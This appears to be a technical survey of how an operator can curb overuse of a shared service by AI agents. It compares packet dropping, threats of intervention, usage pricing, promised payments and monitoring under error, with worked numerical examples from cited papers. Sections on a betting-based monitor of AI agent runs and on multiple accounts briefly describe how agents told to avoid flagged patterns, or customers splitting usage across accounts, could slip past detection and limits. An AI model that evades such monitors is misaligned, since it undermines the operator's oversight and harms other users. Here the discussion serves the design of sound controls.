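*A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari, 2011) provides the closest model of a gatekeeper for an API. Several users send packets to one server at rates they choose. Each user's payoff is its throughput, raised to some power, divided by the average delay. If that power is 1 and the server handles 12 packets per second, this is the running example, with quality equal to one divided by the average delay.

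The server drops each packet with a probability that depends only on the total arrival rate. Gai and colleagues begin with a simple threshold rule, under which the server drops nothing until the total exceeds the best rate, and then drops everything. Every way of dividing the best total between the agents is then an equilibrium. In the running example, these include 3 and 3, 1 and 5, and even 0 and 6. An agent that starts early with heavy traffic could keep most of the capacity, because if the other agent pushed the total above the threshold, the server would drop all of both agents' packets.

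Their alternative is a linear rule. The server starts dropping packets when the total rate reaches $r_1$, and the probability of a drop rises linearly until the server drops everything at a higher rate, $r_2$. Internet routers use a similar method, Random Early Detection, to avoid congestion. Gai and colleagues prove that a suitably chosen linear rule has a single equilibrium, and that users who keep choosing their best reply will reach it. The operator can bring the result as close to the best possible as it likes but can never make it exactly optimal, and the server always drops some packets.

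This differs from the proportional rule with useless load, which reached the optimum without any intervention in equilibrium. The difference arises because dropping requests also shortens the queue. In the running example, an agent's payoff is its share of the traffic multiplied by $T(12 - T)$, where $T$ is the total traffic that the server accepts. The factor $T(12 - T)$ peaks at $T = 6$, so losing a few requests there hardly changes it. An agent that sends more gains a larger share and loses almost nothing from the drops it causes. The drops start to hurt only when accepted traffic falls below 6, and the agents settle slightly below that point. A steeper rule brings them closer to 6.

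In a numerical example from the paper, the server handles 6 packets per second and two users care more about throughput than delay, with a power of 2. They would do best to send 2 each but send 2.4 if left alone. The server starts dropping at a total of 4.30 and drops everything at 4.62. The users then send 4.33 between them, the server drops a tenth of that, and each user's payoff rises from 6.91 to 7.99, where 8 is the best possible. (Gai and colleagues measure the loss as the best possible product of the two payoffs divided by the actual one, and report that it falls from 1.34 to 1.05. Their second figure seems to use packets sent instead of packets served. With packets served, it is 1.004.)

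The proof that the equilibrium is unique also does not account for the trap described above. If each user sends more than 4.62, the server drops everything, and neither can change that by cutting back on its own.

Retries are a more practical worry, because a dropped packet is gone in this model, but an AI agent whose request fails will often send it again. If the two users in the example sent the dropped tenth of their requests again, arrivals would rise to about 4.77, past the point at which the server drops everything. A steep rule works best in theory but leaves the least room for error. *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) explicitly assumes that a user has no interest in increasing its own use when other users increase theirs. An agent that retries aggressively does the opposite, sending more requests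 as congestion makes more of them fail. An operator that uses dropping as a penalty would need to make agents wait before retrying, or count retries towards their limits.

### Promises that cost nothing to keep

An outsider can also steer agents by promising payments instead of making threats. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation* (preliminary version 2003), consider an outsider who cannot charge agents, punish them or change the rules of the service. The outsider can only promise them payments that depend on what everyone does. The agents trust the promise and avoid any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

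In one example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If they choose the same server, each gets half of that server's amount. An outsider who wants them to separate promises the first agent an extra 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now better for the first agent whatever the second does. If the second agent chooses the fast server, the first gets 13 by choosing it too, instead of 4 on the slow one. If the second chooses the slow server, the first gets 6 on the fast one instead of 2. Similarly, the slow server is always better for the second agent. The agents therefore choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

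The letter $k$ in the title stands for what the outsider actually has to pay. For a target $z$, the minimum is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \left[\, U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z) \,\right],$$

the most that each agent could gain by departing alone, added up over all agents. It is zero only if nobody could gain, which means that the target was a Nash equilibrium to begin with. Separating onto two servers was already an equilibrium, and the promises only told the agents which server to take.

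Restraint on a crowded API is not an equilibrium, and promises can only raise payoffs, so an outsider who relies on promises alone has to pay agents to comply. In the running example, each agent could gain 2.25 by departing from 3, so the outsider would have to pay 4.5 in total every time they complied, which is more than the 4 units of welfare that their restraint adds. A threat can be free here because it lowers the payoff from departing.

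An operator could combine a threat that makes the target an equilibrium with a promise that removes the other equilibria. Suppose the operator in the two-agent example uses the proportional rule and also promises a credit worth 5 to any agent that keeps to 3 while the other exceeds it. Keeping to 3 is then the best reply to any amount of overuse, so the overloaded equilibrium disappears and the only equilibrium left is for both agents to use 3. If both comply, the operator never pays the credit.

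Monderer and Tennenholtz warn, however, that agents may collude to collect the promised money, and that a system failure could leave the promiser with unexpected payments. For example, one customer running both agents could let the first go slightly over 3 and collect 5 for the second, which is far more than the resulting penalty.

Promises of payment are also harder to keep free when agents learn by trial and error. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent does about as well over time as it would have done with the best single strategy in hindsight. No fixed total budget is enough to steer such agents to a target if the game goes on long enough, even when the target is already an equilibrium. However, the average payment per round can still shrink towards zero. In the simplest games, Zhang and colleagues prove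 a bound on this average that halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

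## Which does better when the operator sees usage accurately?

With accurate monitoring, either a Pigouvian price of 3 per unit or a threat to add about half a unit of useless load holds the two agents in the running example to 3 units each. Since usage is the same, any difference in welfare must come from what agents pay under the price.

*Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) compares pricing with intervention and finds that intervention does better. The journal version, *Game Theoretic Design of MAC Protocols* (Canzian and Zorzi, 2015), reports the same result. This result depends on counting every payment as a loss and on considering only prices that apply from the first unit of use.

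### The comparison on a radio channel

The model resembles the earlier radio example, in which packets sent in the same time slot all fail, but it has $n$ users. Each user $i$ picks a probability $a_i$ of transmitting and keeps to it in every slot, so its throughput, in packets per slot, is

$$T_i = a_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - a_j).$$

User $i$'s payoff is $\theta_i \ln T_i$, where $T_i$ is its throughput and the weight $\theta_i$ measures how much it cares about throughput. Because of the logarithm, an extra packet matters more to a user that gets few. AI agents would face a similar problem if they tried to save changes to the same file and simultaneous attempts all failed. An ordinary API, like the one in the running example, slows down more gradually.

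As in that example, users left to themselves transmit all the time and nothing gets through.

To find the best level of use, add up the payoffs and see how the total changes with $a_k$. User $k$ gains at a rate of $\theta_k / a_k$ from transmitting more often, and the others lose at a rate of $\sum_{i \neq k} \theta_i / (1 - a_k)$. The two are equal when

$$a_k^* = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_i \theta_i}.$$

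With equal weights, each of $n$ users should transmit in one slot out of $n$.

If the operator charges $p$ per unit of transmission probability, user $k$ transmits more often until its marginal gain, $\theta_k / a_k$, falls to $p$, so it chooses $a_k = \theta_k / p$. A price equal to the sum of all the weights therefore produces the best level of use. This is also the Pigouvian price, because at the best level of use the marginal harm to others, $\sum_{i \neq k} \theta_i / (1 - a_k^*)$, equals the same sum.

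The intervention in this model affects one user at a time. When a packet arrives, the receiver sends back a short acknowledgement, and the operator's device can jam it, which makes the packet worthless to its sender. Under the proportional rule, the device jams a fraction $r(a_k - a_k^*)$ of user $k$'s acknowledgements whenever the user exceeds its target. The user's throughput is then proportional to

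$$a_k \left[ 1 - r (a_k - a_k^*) \right].$$

Just above the target, a user's throughput changes in proportion to $1 - r a_k^*$, so the user gains nothing by exceeding the target if $r$ is at least $1/a_k^*$. With five equal users, the target is 20% of slots and the minimum $r$ is 5, which means the device jams 5% of acknowledgements for every percentage point of excess. A user that transmits in 30% of slots loses half its acknowledgements and gets three-quarters of the throughput it would have had at 20%. At 40% it gets nothing.

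So both remedies lead to the same usage and throughput. Under intervention, nobody exceeds the target and the device never jams anything. Under pricing, each user pays the price times its usage, which equals its weight, $\theta_k$. Canzian and colleagues subtract these payments from welfare. The table applies their formulas to users with a weight of 1.

| Users | Total throughput under either remedy | Welfare, intervention | Welfare, pricing |
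|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −12.5 | −17.5 |
| 20 | 0.38 | −79.4 | −99.4 |

Welfare is negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so only the differences matter. The gap between the two schemes always equals the number of users. Canzian's thesis plots both curves for 2 to 20 users, and the gap widens in the same way. A gap of 1 per user is large. Subtracting 1 from a logarithm is the same as dividing the original number by about 2.7, so paying the charge hurts a user as much as losing 63% of its throughput.

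The logarithm also makes a user's total payment independent of the price. Once the price $p$ is high enough to make a user hold back, the user transmits with probability $\theta_k / p$ and so pays $\theta_k$. Raising the price further reduces use but leaves the bill unchanged. An operator that counts payments as lost therefore still chooses the Pigouvian price in this model, because it can't reduce that loss and can only improve usage.

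### If the money disappears

In the running example, the bill depends on the price. With a charge of $p$ per unit, each agent uses $(12 - p)/3$ and keeps a payoff of $\left((12 - p)/3\right)^2$ after paying. This payoff falls as the price rises, from 16 at a price of zero to 9 at a price of 3. An operator that treats payments as worthless should therefore charge nothing and accept the overuse. On the radio channel, by contrast, charging a price is much better than no management even if the revenue is lost, because without management nothing gets through.

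Each agent keeps 9, the same as under the permanent load of 3 units of dummy traffic. For the agents, a Pigouvian price whose revenue is not returned to them is exactly the same as that slowdown, since both take 3 off the value of every unit they use. Unlike the dummy traffic, the price also raises 18 in revenue that somebody can spend.

Whether those 18 units count depends on the operator's aim. Park and van der Schaar call a manager "benevolent" if it cares only about users' payoffs after payment. A "total welfare maximizing" manager counts users' total benefit from the service minus the cost of running it, so payments cancel out. A self-interested manager wants the largest profit. A benevolent manager would prefer intervention, which gives welfare of 36, to the charge of 3, which gives 18. A total welfare maximizing manager would be indifferent, because welfare is 36 either way.

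Canzian and colleagues justify the first view by saying that it's unclear what to do with the money unless a profit-making company runs the network. But companies run most of the services that AI agents share, and they have costs to cover. Threats raise no revenue, so an operator that relies on them must cover its costs some other way. Suppose the service costs 10 to run. Under intervention, the operator could charge each agent a flat fee of 5, leaving each with 13. Under pricing, it could keep 10 of the 18 it collects and return 4 to each agent, which also leaves each with 13.

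### Giving the money back

If the operator has no costs and returns 9 to each agent, each ends up with 18, as under intervention. But the refund must not depend on the agent's own use. If the operator refunded whatever each agent paid, using the service would be free again and both agents would return to a usage level of 4.

Even an equal split of the revenue weakens the charge when there are few agents. With two agents, each unit an agent uses adds 3 to the revenue, but the agent gets half of that back, so its net charge is 1.5 per unit and each agent uses 3.5. The operator can fix this by giving each agent the money the other paid. An agent can't change that amount by changing its own use, so it still faces the full charge of 3 per unit. With more agents, the operator can divide each agent's payment equally among the others, which always returns exactly what it collected.

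| What happens to the charge | Each agent uses | Each agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 4 | 16 |
| 3 per unit, nobody benefits from the money | 3 | 9 |
| 3 per unit, each agent gets its own payment back | 4 | 16 |
| 3 per unit, agents split the revenue equally | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 per unit, each agent gets the other's payment | 3 | 18 |

The operator could also keep the equal split and double the price to 6, so that each unit costs 3 after the refund. MacKie-Mason and Varian's formula also gives a price of 6, which was too high for two agents without refunds. With a hundred agents, an equal split returns only 1% of an agent's own payment to it, so the distortion hardly matters.

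Paying a refund to every account gives customers an incentive to open more accounts, because a customer with ten accounts collects ten refunds. An operator could avoid this by paying refunds only to verified customers, or by using the revenue to lower a subscription fee that customers would have paid anyway.

Returning all the money is harder when the operator doesn't know what access is worth to each agent and must learn it from their bids. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, describe the usual approach as giving access to those who value it most, then returning as much money as possible without distorting the bids. They question the first step, because allocating access less efficiently can leave participants better off once payments are included.

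Park and van der Schaar point out that a uniform price favours users with high incomes, who notice the charge less. Even if the operator refunds all charges, an agent working for a bank may keep sending low-value requests at a price that makes a student's agent stop. The sum of payoffs, measured in money, doesn't show this advantage.

### Charges that nobody pays

In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (2005), Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden study taxes that cannot be refunded. In their model, a fixed amount of traffic crosses a network, and each user picks the route with the lowest total of delay and taxes. This resembles AI agents choosing which servers to use for a job of a given size.

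The main example is a network with two routes. Each route has one link that always takes 1 unit of time and one variable link, whose delay equals the share of traffic on it. The first route starts with its variable link, and the second ends with its variable link. If half the traffic takes each route, everyone's journey takes 1.5 units. If an instant shortcut then connects the end of the first variable link to the start of the second, everyone takes both variable links and the journey takes 2 units. This slowdown from adding a link is called Braess's paradox.

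The Pigouvian taxes here are 0.5 on each crowded link and nothing elsewhere. They restore the journey time of 1.5, but every user also pays 0.5, so the total cost is 2 again. A tax of 0.5 on the shortcut instead lowers the total cost to 1.5. It makes the shortcut no cheaper than the ordinary routes, so traffic splits evenly between those routes and nobody pays the tax.

Cole and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. If the delay on every link rises linearly with traffic, Pigouvian taxes never reduce the total cost of delay plus taxes. Suppose a link's delay is $ax + b$ when it carries traffic $x$. The Pigouvian tax is $ax$ at the best traffic level, so users face a combined cost of $2ax + b$. If every link had this cost, half the traffic would face the same cost per journey as all the traffic does without taxes. Adding back the other half can't lower anyone's cost, so users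 are at least as badly off with the taxes as without them.

The same holds if delay rises with a fixed power of traffic on every link. Cole and colleagues found an exception with delays that jump almost like steps, but they call it contrived. However, according to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), Karakostas and Kolliopoulos showed in 2005 that for some kinds of delay, taxes bring selfish traffic closer to the best possible result even when tolls count as part of the cost.

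Cole and colleagues also show that in networks where delay is a linear function of traffic, no set of taxes does better than closing the right links. An operator that can't refund what it charges might therefore do better to remove a tool or a route than to charge for all of them.

The tax on the shortcut works like conditional intervention because it deters a choice and agents pay only if they make that choice. Ordinary usage charges can work this way too. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent gets 3 units free and pays 3 for every unit beyond that. If the other agent uses 3, an agent that goes slightly over 3 gains 3 per extra unit before the charge, and less as it goes further. The charge cancels or exceeds that gain, so the agent stays at 3. Both agents get 18 and neither pays anything. The charge also eliminates the overloaded outcome, as an ordinary Pigouvian price does.

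The same tariff works on the radio channel. With a free allowance of $a_k^*$ and the Pigouvian price on anything above it, five users reach a welfare of −12.5, the same as under intervention. Canzian and colleagues consider only prices that rise in a straight line from zero, because users might not accept complicated ones, and they say this loses little performance. But when payments are counted as lost, this restriction accounts for the whole gap between pricing and intervention. An allowance followed by a charge is a simple tariff that mobile phone plans have used for decades.

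The allowance has two drawbacks. The operator must set a target for each agent, as it would for intervention, whereas on the radio channel one price works for every agent. The allowance also restricts an agent needlessly when the other is idle, as a fixed cap does, holding it to 4.5 units instead of 6. A Pigouvian price that followed the load would then fall to zero.

### Paying with delay or wasted work

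Some payments can't be returned because nobody receives them. Economists call this money burning. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) points out that computer systems can often charge users this way by making the service worse. A network can delay or drop traffic, and some anti-spam proposals make each sender's computer solve an otherwise useless puzzle before it can send a message.

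In the earlier example of a queue in the busy hour, a request costs its sender 100 with or without the price of 90. Without the price, the whole cost is waiting, which discourages requests as a price would but is very wasteful because nobody receives anything in return. When the operator charges the price, nine-tenths of the cost becomes money that it can return or spend.

Hartline and Roughgarden ask when burning payments is worthwhile. Suppose two users want access but only one can have it. Access is worth 10 to the first and 6 to the second. If the operator runs an auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid, the first user wins and pays 6. If that payment is burned, the remaining benefit is 4. A free lottery between them would yield 8 on average. If access is worth only 2 to the second user, the auction leaves 8 and the lottery 6. The lottery is better whenever the higher value is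 less than three times the lower one.

With many users, the best method depends on how their valuations of access are distributed. If the valuations are spread evenly over a range, a free lottery is best. If a few users value access far more than the rest, making everyone compete through delays or puzzles can be worth the waste because it identifies those few.

Hartline and Roughgarden also measure how much worse burned payments are than real money. For $n$ users competing for $k$ places, a simple scheme always preserves at least a fraction

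$$\frac{1}{2\left(1 + \log_2 (n/k)\right)}$$

of the value that real payments could achieve. (The proof assumes that $n$ and $k$ are powers of 2.) They call the cost of burning "relatively modest" because the fraction shrinks so slowly as users are added. With 1,024 users and 8 places, though, the guarantee is only a sixteenth. A lottery could do worse still, preserving as little as 1/128 if only eight of the users value access at all.

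These losses occur only when the operator actually makes the service worse. A rate limiter that slows everyone all day does this, but one that slows only agents above an announced limit causes no such loss as long as they all stay below it.

### Charges inside one company or one training run

When a company charges its own teams for using a shared model, the money moves from one internal budget to another. The company as a whole loses nothing, so cost is no reason for it to prefer threats of intervention to charges. The teams might still object, but the company could address that with a refund that doesn't depend on use, such as a larger fixed budget for every team.

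A penalty in an agent's training reward costs users even less, because it isn't paid in money. If a penalty of 3 points per unit teaches the two agents to use 3 units each, their users get the full 18, with no charge to refund.

Canzian and colleagues warn that made-up prices work only for cooperative users, and that selfish users must be charged real money. Training an agent with a penalty removes the need for real charges as long as the agent keeps the restraint it learned. But a customer who can switch to an agent trained without the penalty has a reason to do so, because the new agent would benefit from the restraint of the others.

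## What happens when monitoring makes mistakes?

A threat is harmless only if the operator never carries it out, and so far that has depended on accurate monitoring. Monitoring can produce a false alarm, where the operator flags an agent that met its target, or a missed detection, where it overlooks one that didn't. An API operator can count each account's requests almost perfectly, but it may have to guess how much load a long request caused, or whether a burst of traffic came from overuse or from retries after a fault in the service.

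### Why the best outcome moves out of reach

Park and van der Schaar prove that no intervention rule can reach the best outcome if agents left alone would not reach it, intervening always lowers welfare, and the operator sees one of a finite number of signals, each of which can occur whatever the agents do. One such signal is a slow minute, which is more likely when agents overuse the service but can also happen when they all comply.

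Suppose a rule achieved the best outcome. Intervention always does damage, so the operator could never intervene while the agents were at that outcome. But every signal can occur there, so the rule could not prescribe intervention after any signal. The agents would then overuse the service, as they do without a rule. To deter overuse, the operator has to penalise agents after some signals, and compliant agents sometimes produce those signals too.

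The size of the loss depends on how informative the signals are. In an example from the same paper, two users each choose a usage of 1 or 1.19. Quality is either high (5) or low (1), and a user's payoff is quality times usage. The operator sees only the quality and can shut the service down for both users. Quality is high 80% of the time if only one user chooses 1.19, and 65% of the time if both do. The table applies the paper's formulas to three values for how often quality is high when both users choose 1.

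| High quality when both hold back | Best possible payoff per user | With the best intervention rule | With no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of the time | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.28 |
| 94% | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.28 |
| 90% | 4.60 | 4.28 | 4.28 |

At 96% accuracy, the operator shuts the service down after about four in five low-quality periods, with almost no loss. At 94%, the operator can no longer get both users to hold back all the time. Its best option is to have each user hold back at random about 69% of the time, because one user's overuse is easier to detect when the other is overusing too. At 90%, any threat that works does more harm than good, so the operator should never intervene.

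### False alarms in the two-agent example

In the running example, complying is worth 18 to an agent, and the best departure, to a usage of 4.5, is worth 20.25. Suppose the operator checks each agent in every period, and an agent that it flags loses the whole benefit of that period. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the operator flags a compliant agent and $\delta$ the chance that it flags one that uses 4.5. The threat deters this departure if

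$$18(1-\alpha) \;\geq\; 20.25(1-\delta).$$

With 5% false alarms, a detection rate of about 16% is enough to make overuse unprofitable. However, the false alarms lower compliant agents' average from 18 to 17.1.

| False alarms | Detection needed | Average payoff of a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 18.0 |
| 5% | 16% | 17.1 |
| 11% | 21% | 16.0 |
| 20% | 29% | 14.4 |

Above about 11% false alarms, compliant agents would do better with no scheme at all, since each would then get 16.

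Monitoring also has to deter small departures from the target. If the chance of a flag stayed at 5% up to a usage of 3.5, an agent could use 3.5 and average 18.3. Just above the target, the chance of a flag has to rise by about 1.6 percentage points for every extra tenth of a unit of usage.

The operator doesn't have to take the whole benefit. In a separate paper on imperfect monitoring, Park and van der Schaar show that the best rule punishes just enough to deter. The resulting loss depends only on $L$, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the two-agent example, a compliant agent loses on average

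$$\frac{2.25}{1.125L - 1}.$$

With 5% false alarms and 16% detection, $L$ is about 3.1 and the loss is 0.9. If detection improves to 50%, $L$ is 10, the operator needs to take only a quarter of a flagged agent's benefit, and the average loss falls to 0.22. Better detection therefore helps compliant agents even if the false alarm rate stays the same.

### Why a simple price tolerates errors

Under a price of 3 per unit, an agent whose measured usage is 0.2 too high overpays by 0.6, and one whose usage is 0.2 too low underpays by the same amount. If the errors average zero at every level of use, they leave the expected bill unchanged, and so the agent's best choice as well. (A customer with a tight budget may still mind the odd wrong bill.)

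Even a systematic error does little harm. If the meter overcounts by 10%, the effective price rises from 3 to 3.3 and each agent uses 2.9 instead of 3. Welfare falls from 36 to 35.96, counting payments as transfers.

This tolerance depends on charging the same price for every unit. The earlier tariff allows 3 free units and charges 3 for each further unit. Suppose errors of up to 1 unit in either direction are equally likely. An agent that uses exactly 3 units pays when the meter reads high but gets nothing back when it reads low, so the tariff, like a threat, penalises compliant agents when monitoring is inaccurate. Using slightly more costs the agent only 1.5 per unit on average, because the charge applies only half the time. Each agent therefore uses 3.33 units, pays 1.33 on average and ends up with 16.4 instead of 18.

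### Pricing and intervention on a noisy radio channel

Canzian and colleagues add errors to their radio model, in which $n$ equal users should each transmit in one slot out of $n$. The operator can tell users apart, but its estimate of each user's transmission probability is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. They consider cases where nobody knows about the errors, where only the designer of the scheme does, and where everyone does. As before, they count payments as lost.

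When everyone knows that estimates are off by at most 0.1, the operator can set the limit 0.1 above the target and jam all the acknowledgements of any user whose estimate exceeds it. The impossibility result doesn't apply here, because an error can never push the estimate of a user at the target over the limit and trigger the penalty.

With up to five users, intervention achieves the best possible welfare despite monitoring errors. With five users, each has a target of transmitting in 20% of slots and a limit of 30%. A user that transmits in 21% raises its throughput by 5% but also runs a 5% risk of losing all of it, so it gains nothing. With ten users the target is 10%, and one extra percentage point raises throughput by 10% for the same 5% risk. Users would therefore exceed the target and accept some penalties. For groups larger than five, Canzian and colleagues keep the limit at 30%, and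 each user transmits in 20% of slots however many users there are. Collisions become more frequent as the group grows, and pricing outperforms intervention from about 15 users, or from about nine if errors can be as large as 0.2.

Errors affect pricing much less. With up to ten users, each user pays the right amount on average. Beyond that, the targets are so low that some estimates would be negative. The operator counts these as zero, so the average estimate is too high. With 20 users who don't know about the errors, the average overcharge is 12.5%.

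The crossover at 15 users depends on the 30% limit. Canzian and colleagues find that a stricter limit works better with more than nine users, even though it sometimes penalises them. With 15 users and a limit of 15%, the model's formulas imply that each user transmits in 12.5% of slots and loses 37.5% of its acknowledgements to jamming. Welfare is then −66, compared with −71 under the 30% limit and −72 under pricing. With the best limit, intervention still does slightly better than pricing at 30 users.

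How payments are counted matters more than the limit. If they count as a transfer, pricing performs as well as intervention with up to five users and better with six or more.

In the other two cases, the users don't know about the errors, so they transmit exactly at their targets. About half the estimates are too high and trigger some jamming. Under the gentlest proportional rule that deters overuse, a user loses 12.5% of its acknowledgements with five users and 25% with ten, but never more than half. The charge is equivalent to a 63% loss, so intervention does better than pricing for any number of users, but only because the payments count as lost. A designer who knows about the errors can raise the targets slightly, from 20% to 22% with five users, but this helps very little.

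### Watching longer or acting sooner

More observations make it easier to tell overuse from bad luck, but they also give an overuser more time to benefit. Park and van der Schaar examine this trade-off on a radio channel with five users and a period of 100 slots. Each user transmits in either 20% or 80% of slots. For the first part of the period, called the test phase, a device records only whether each slot is busy or idle. It then sets how much to jam the channel for the remaining slots.

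If everyone complies, about 33% of slots are idle. A single user that transmits in 80% of slots cuts this to 8%, so a shortage of idle slots suggests overuse. A one-slot test phase gives too little evidence to support any working threat. An overuser gets packets through at four times the rate of a compliant user, so after 25 slots it has sent as many as it would have by complying for the whole period, and no later jamming could make it worse off. Because detection is imperfect, the longest workable test phase is only 20 slots.

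The best length is 18 slots. At that length, the device always jams the channel if it has recorded two or fewer idle slots, and nearly always if it has recorded three. The paper's formulas imply that it jams the channel in 94% of periods with one overuser and in 11% of periods in which everyone complies. Total throughput is 0.37 packets per slot, compared with 0.41 under perfect monitoring.

An AI agent that finishes its job during the test phase would escape the penalty. The model covers only one period, but an operator with long-standing customers can carry penalties over into later periods.

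The operator also doesn't have to fix the length of the test in advance. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new observation makes a false alarm more likely, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the agent is deviating from a benchmark, such as an equilibrium or a specified policy. If the agent is not deviating, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the operator watches.

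In the two-agent example, the check flags 5% of compliant agents and 16% of overusers. Instead of penalising every flag, the operator could multiply the stake by 3.1 after a flag and by 0.89 after a clean check, and act only when the stake reaches 100. An overuser's stake takes about 60 periods to reach that level. By then the overuser has gained about 135, so the operator would have to suspend it for at least eight periods to make overuse unprofitable. The risk that a compliant agent is ever penalised falls to 1%, instead of 5% in every period. Small departures take much longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues prove a bound on detection time that roughly quadruples when the gain from deviating halves.

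### A betting test for AI agents

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to AI agents. A search algorithm uses records of past runs, some that needed an intervention and some that didn't, to combine simple conditions, such as a tool error or a repeated action, into a short list of rules. At each step of a new run, the monitor fires if any rule applies. With the settings in the paper's experiment, the evidence starts at 1, rises by 6.5% whenever the monitor fires and falls by 23% whenever it doesn't. The system intervenes when the evidence reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

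Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of wrongly stopping the next good run. The bound is the sum of the chance that the run looks unlike most good runs in the training data and the chance that the bets succeed by luck. In their illustration these are 2% and 1%, so the bound is 3%. The bound holds at a confidence level the operator chooses. A similar bound limits the chance of missing a run that needs intervention, but it weakens as the operator demands more evidence before acting. Both bounds assume that future runs resemble past runs of the same type, and that leaving one run out of the training data rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much.

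One test of the method used a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, and 300 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The monitor was trained on 180 runs and tested on the other 120. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. Among the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the monitor.

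The false-alarm rate of 13.6% is far above the 1% risk from betting, partly because the training procedure allowed one in ten good runs to look suspicious. With only 22 good runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. In the two-agent example, a monitor with the measured rates would deter overuse. But if each flag took away an agent's whole benefit, compliant agents would average 15.5, less than the 16 they would get with no scheme. Taking 64% of the benefit would still deter overuse, and compliant agents would average 16.4.

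Chen and colleagues designed their monitor to detect runs that are going to fail. An overuser, unlike a failing agent, might try to avoid detection. Once customers know which patterns lead to a penalty, they can instruct their agents to avoid those patterns. Future overuse would then no longer resemble past overuse, so the bound on missed detections would not hold. The bound on false alarms could still hold if compliant agents kept behaving as before.

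### When the operator sees only the total

Sometimes the operator can't tell whose usage it is measuring, for example when many agents reach a database through one shared gateway. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses a similar problem, in which team members share what they produce and nobody can observe individual effort. Holmström proved that if the members always divide up exactly what the team produces, no way of dividing it leads everyone to choose the best level of effort. Border (2004) explains why in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*. A drop in output doesn't reveal who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to deter them from slacking. Total pay would then have to fall by several times the drop in output, but it can fall only as much as output does.

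The same problem arises when the operator of a shared service must return all the money it collects. In the two-agent example, suppose charges can depend only on total use. To keep both agents at 3, each must lose about 3 for every unit of total use above 6. Together they lose about 6 per unit, and the operator cannot give this back without weakening the deterrent. Earlier, the operator solved this problem by giving each agent the other's payment, but that required measuring each agent's use.

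The operator can avoid the problem by keeping the money when the total is too high. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a 1985 working paper that a journal published in 1988, Segerson proposes this for farms that pollute a river. The regulator can measure pollution in the water but not what each farm contributes. Under the scheme, which economists call an ambient charge, each farm pays in proportion to the amount by which total pollution exceeds a target, and receives a subsidy if the total is below it.

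In the two-agent example, each agent would pay $3(T - 6)$, where $T$ is total use. One more unit costs an agent 3, as under the Pigouvian price, so each agent uses 3 units. Total use is then 6, and neither agent pays anything. Like the simple price, this charge still works when monitoring errors average zero.

However, each agent also pays for everyone else's excess. With a hundred agents, the rate is 5.94 per unit. If one agent mistakenly uses 0.1 units too much, every agent pays an extra 0.59, which is more than the 0.36 that each gets from the service. Segerson also warns that the total subsidies could far exceed the benefit of cleaner water, because each farm gets credit for the entire reduction.

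Segerson's alternative is a fixed penalty on every polluter when the total exceeds the target. This kind of group penalty also works in Holmström's model, but *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that it doesn't generally lead to the best outcome when members dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible. An operator might therefore divide its agents into small pools, each with its own share of capacity, though spare capacity in one pool then can't relieve another.

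A regulator can also impose the ambient charge only if polluters miss a voluntary target. Segerson and Wu (2006) analyse this policy, which amounts to conditional intervention against a group. Polluters may meet the target without ever paying the charge, but whether this is the only equilibrium depends on how the charge is designed and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

### One customer with several accounts

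An operator may measure every account's use perfectly and still not know who owns it. Suppose the limit in the two-agent example is 3 units per account, and one customer opens a second account. If the other customer uses 3, the first can split its best total of 4.5 into 2.25 per account, which is within the limit. If the other customer also opens a second account, they each use 4 and get 16, as they would with no limit, and no account is ever flagged.

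A price of 3 per unit doesn't have this weakness. A customer that uses 4.5 units pays 13.5 however it divides them among accounts, so its best total is still 3. A free allowance for each account would bring the problem back, because a second account would double the allowance.

Extra accounts also weaken long penalties, because a customer suspended for eight periods could open a new account the same day. The operator can apply limits to verified customers instead of accounts, but checking identities costs money and creates new errors. For instance, two unrelated customers who use the same company network might look like one.

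A price causes a different problem when one customer owns both agents. That customer already bears all the harm the agents do to each other, so it would choose a total of 6 without any charge. A price of 3 per unit reduces the total to 4.5 and welfare from 36 to 33.75, even if payments count as transfers. A limit of 3 per agent would have preserved the best outcome.

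## Which asks the operator to know less about the agents?

The operator needed a formula for each agent's payoff to find the price of 3 and the threat of half a unit of useless load. A real operator sees the agents' requests but can only guess what they are worth to the agents. Park and van der Schaar argue that intervention needs less of this knowledge than pricing. That holds if the operator already knows how much each agent should use, but an operator that still has to work this out may do better with a price.

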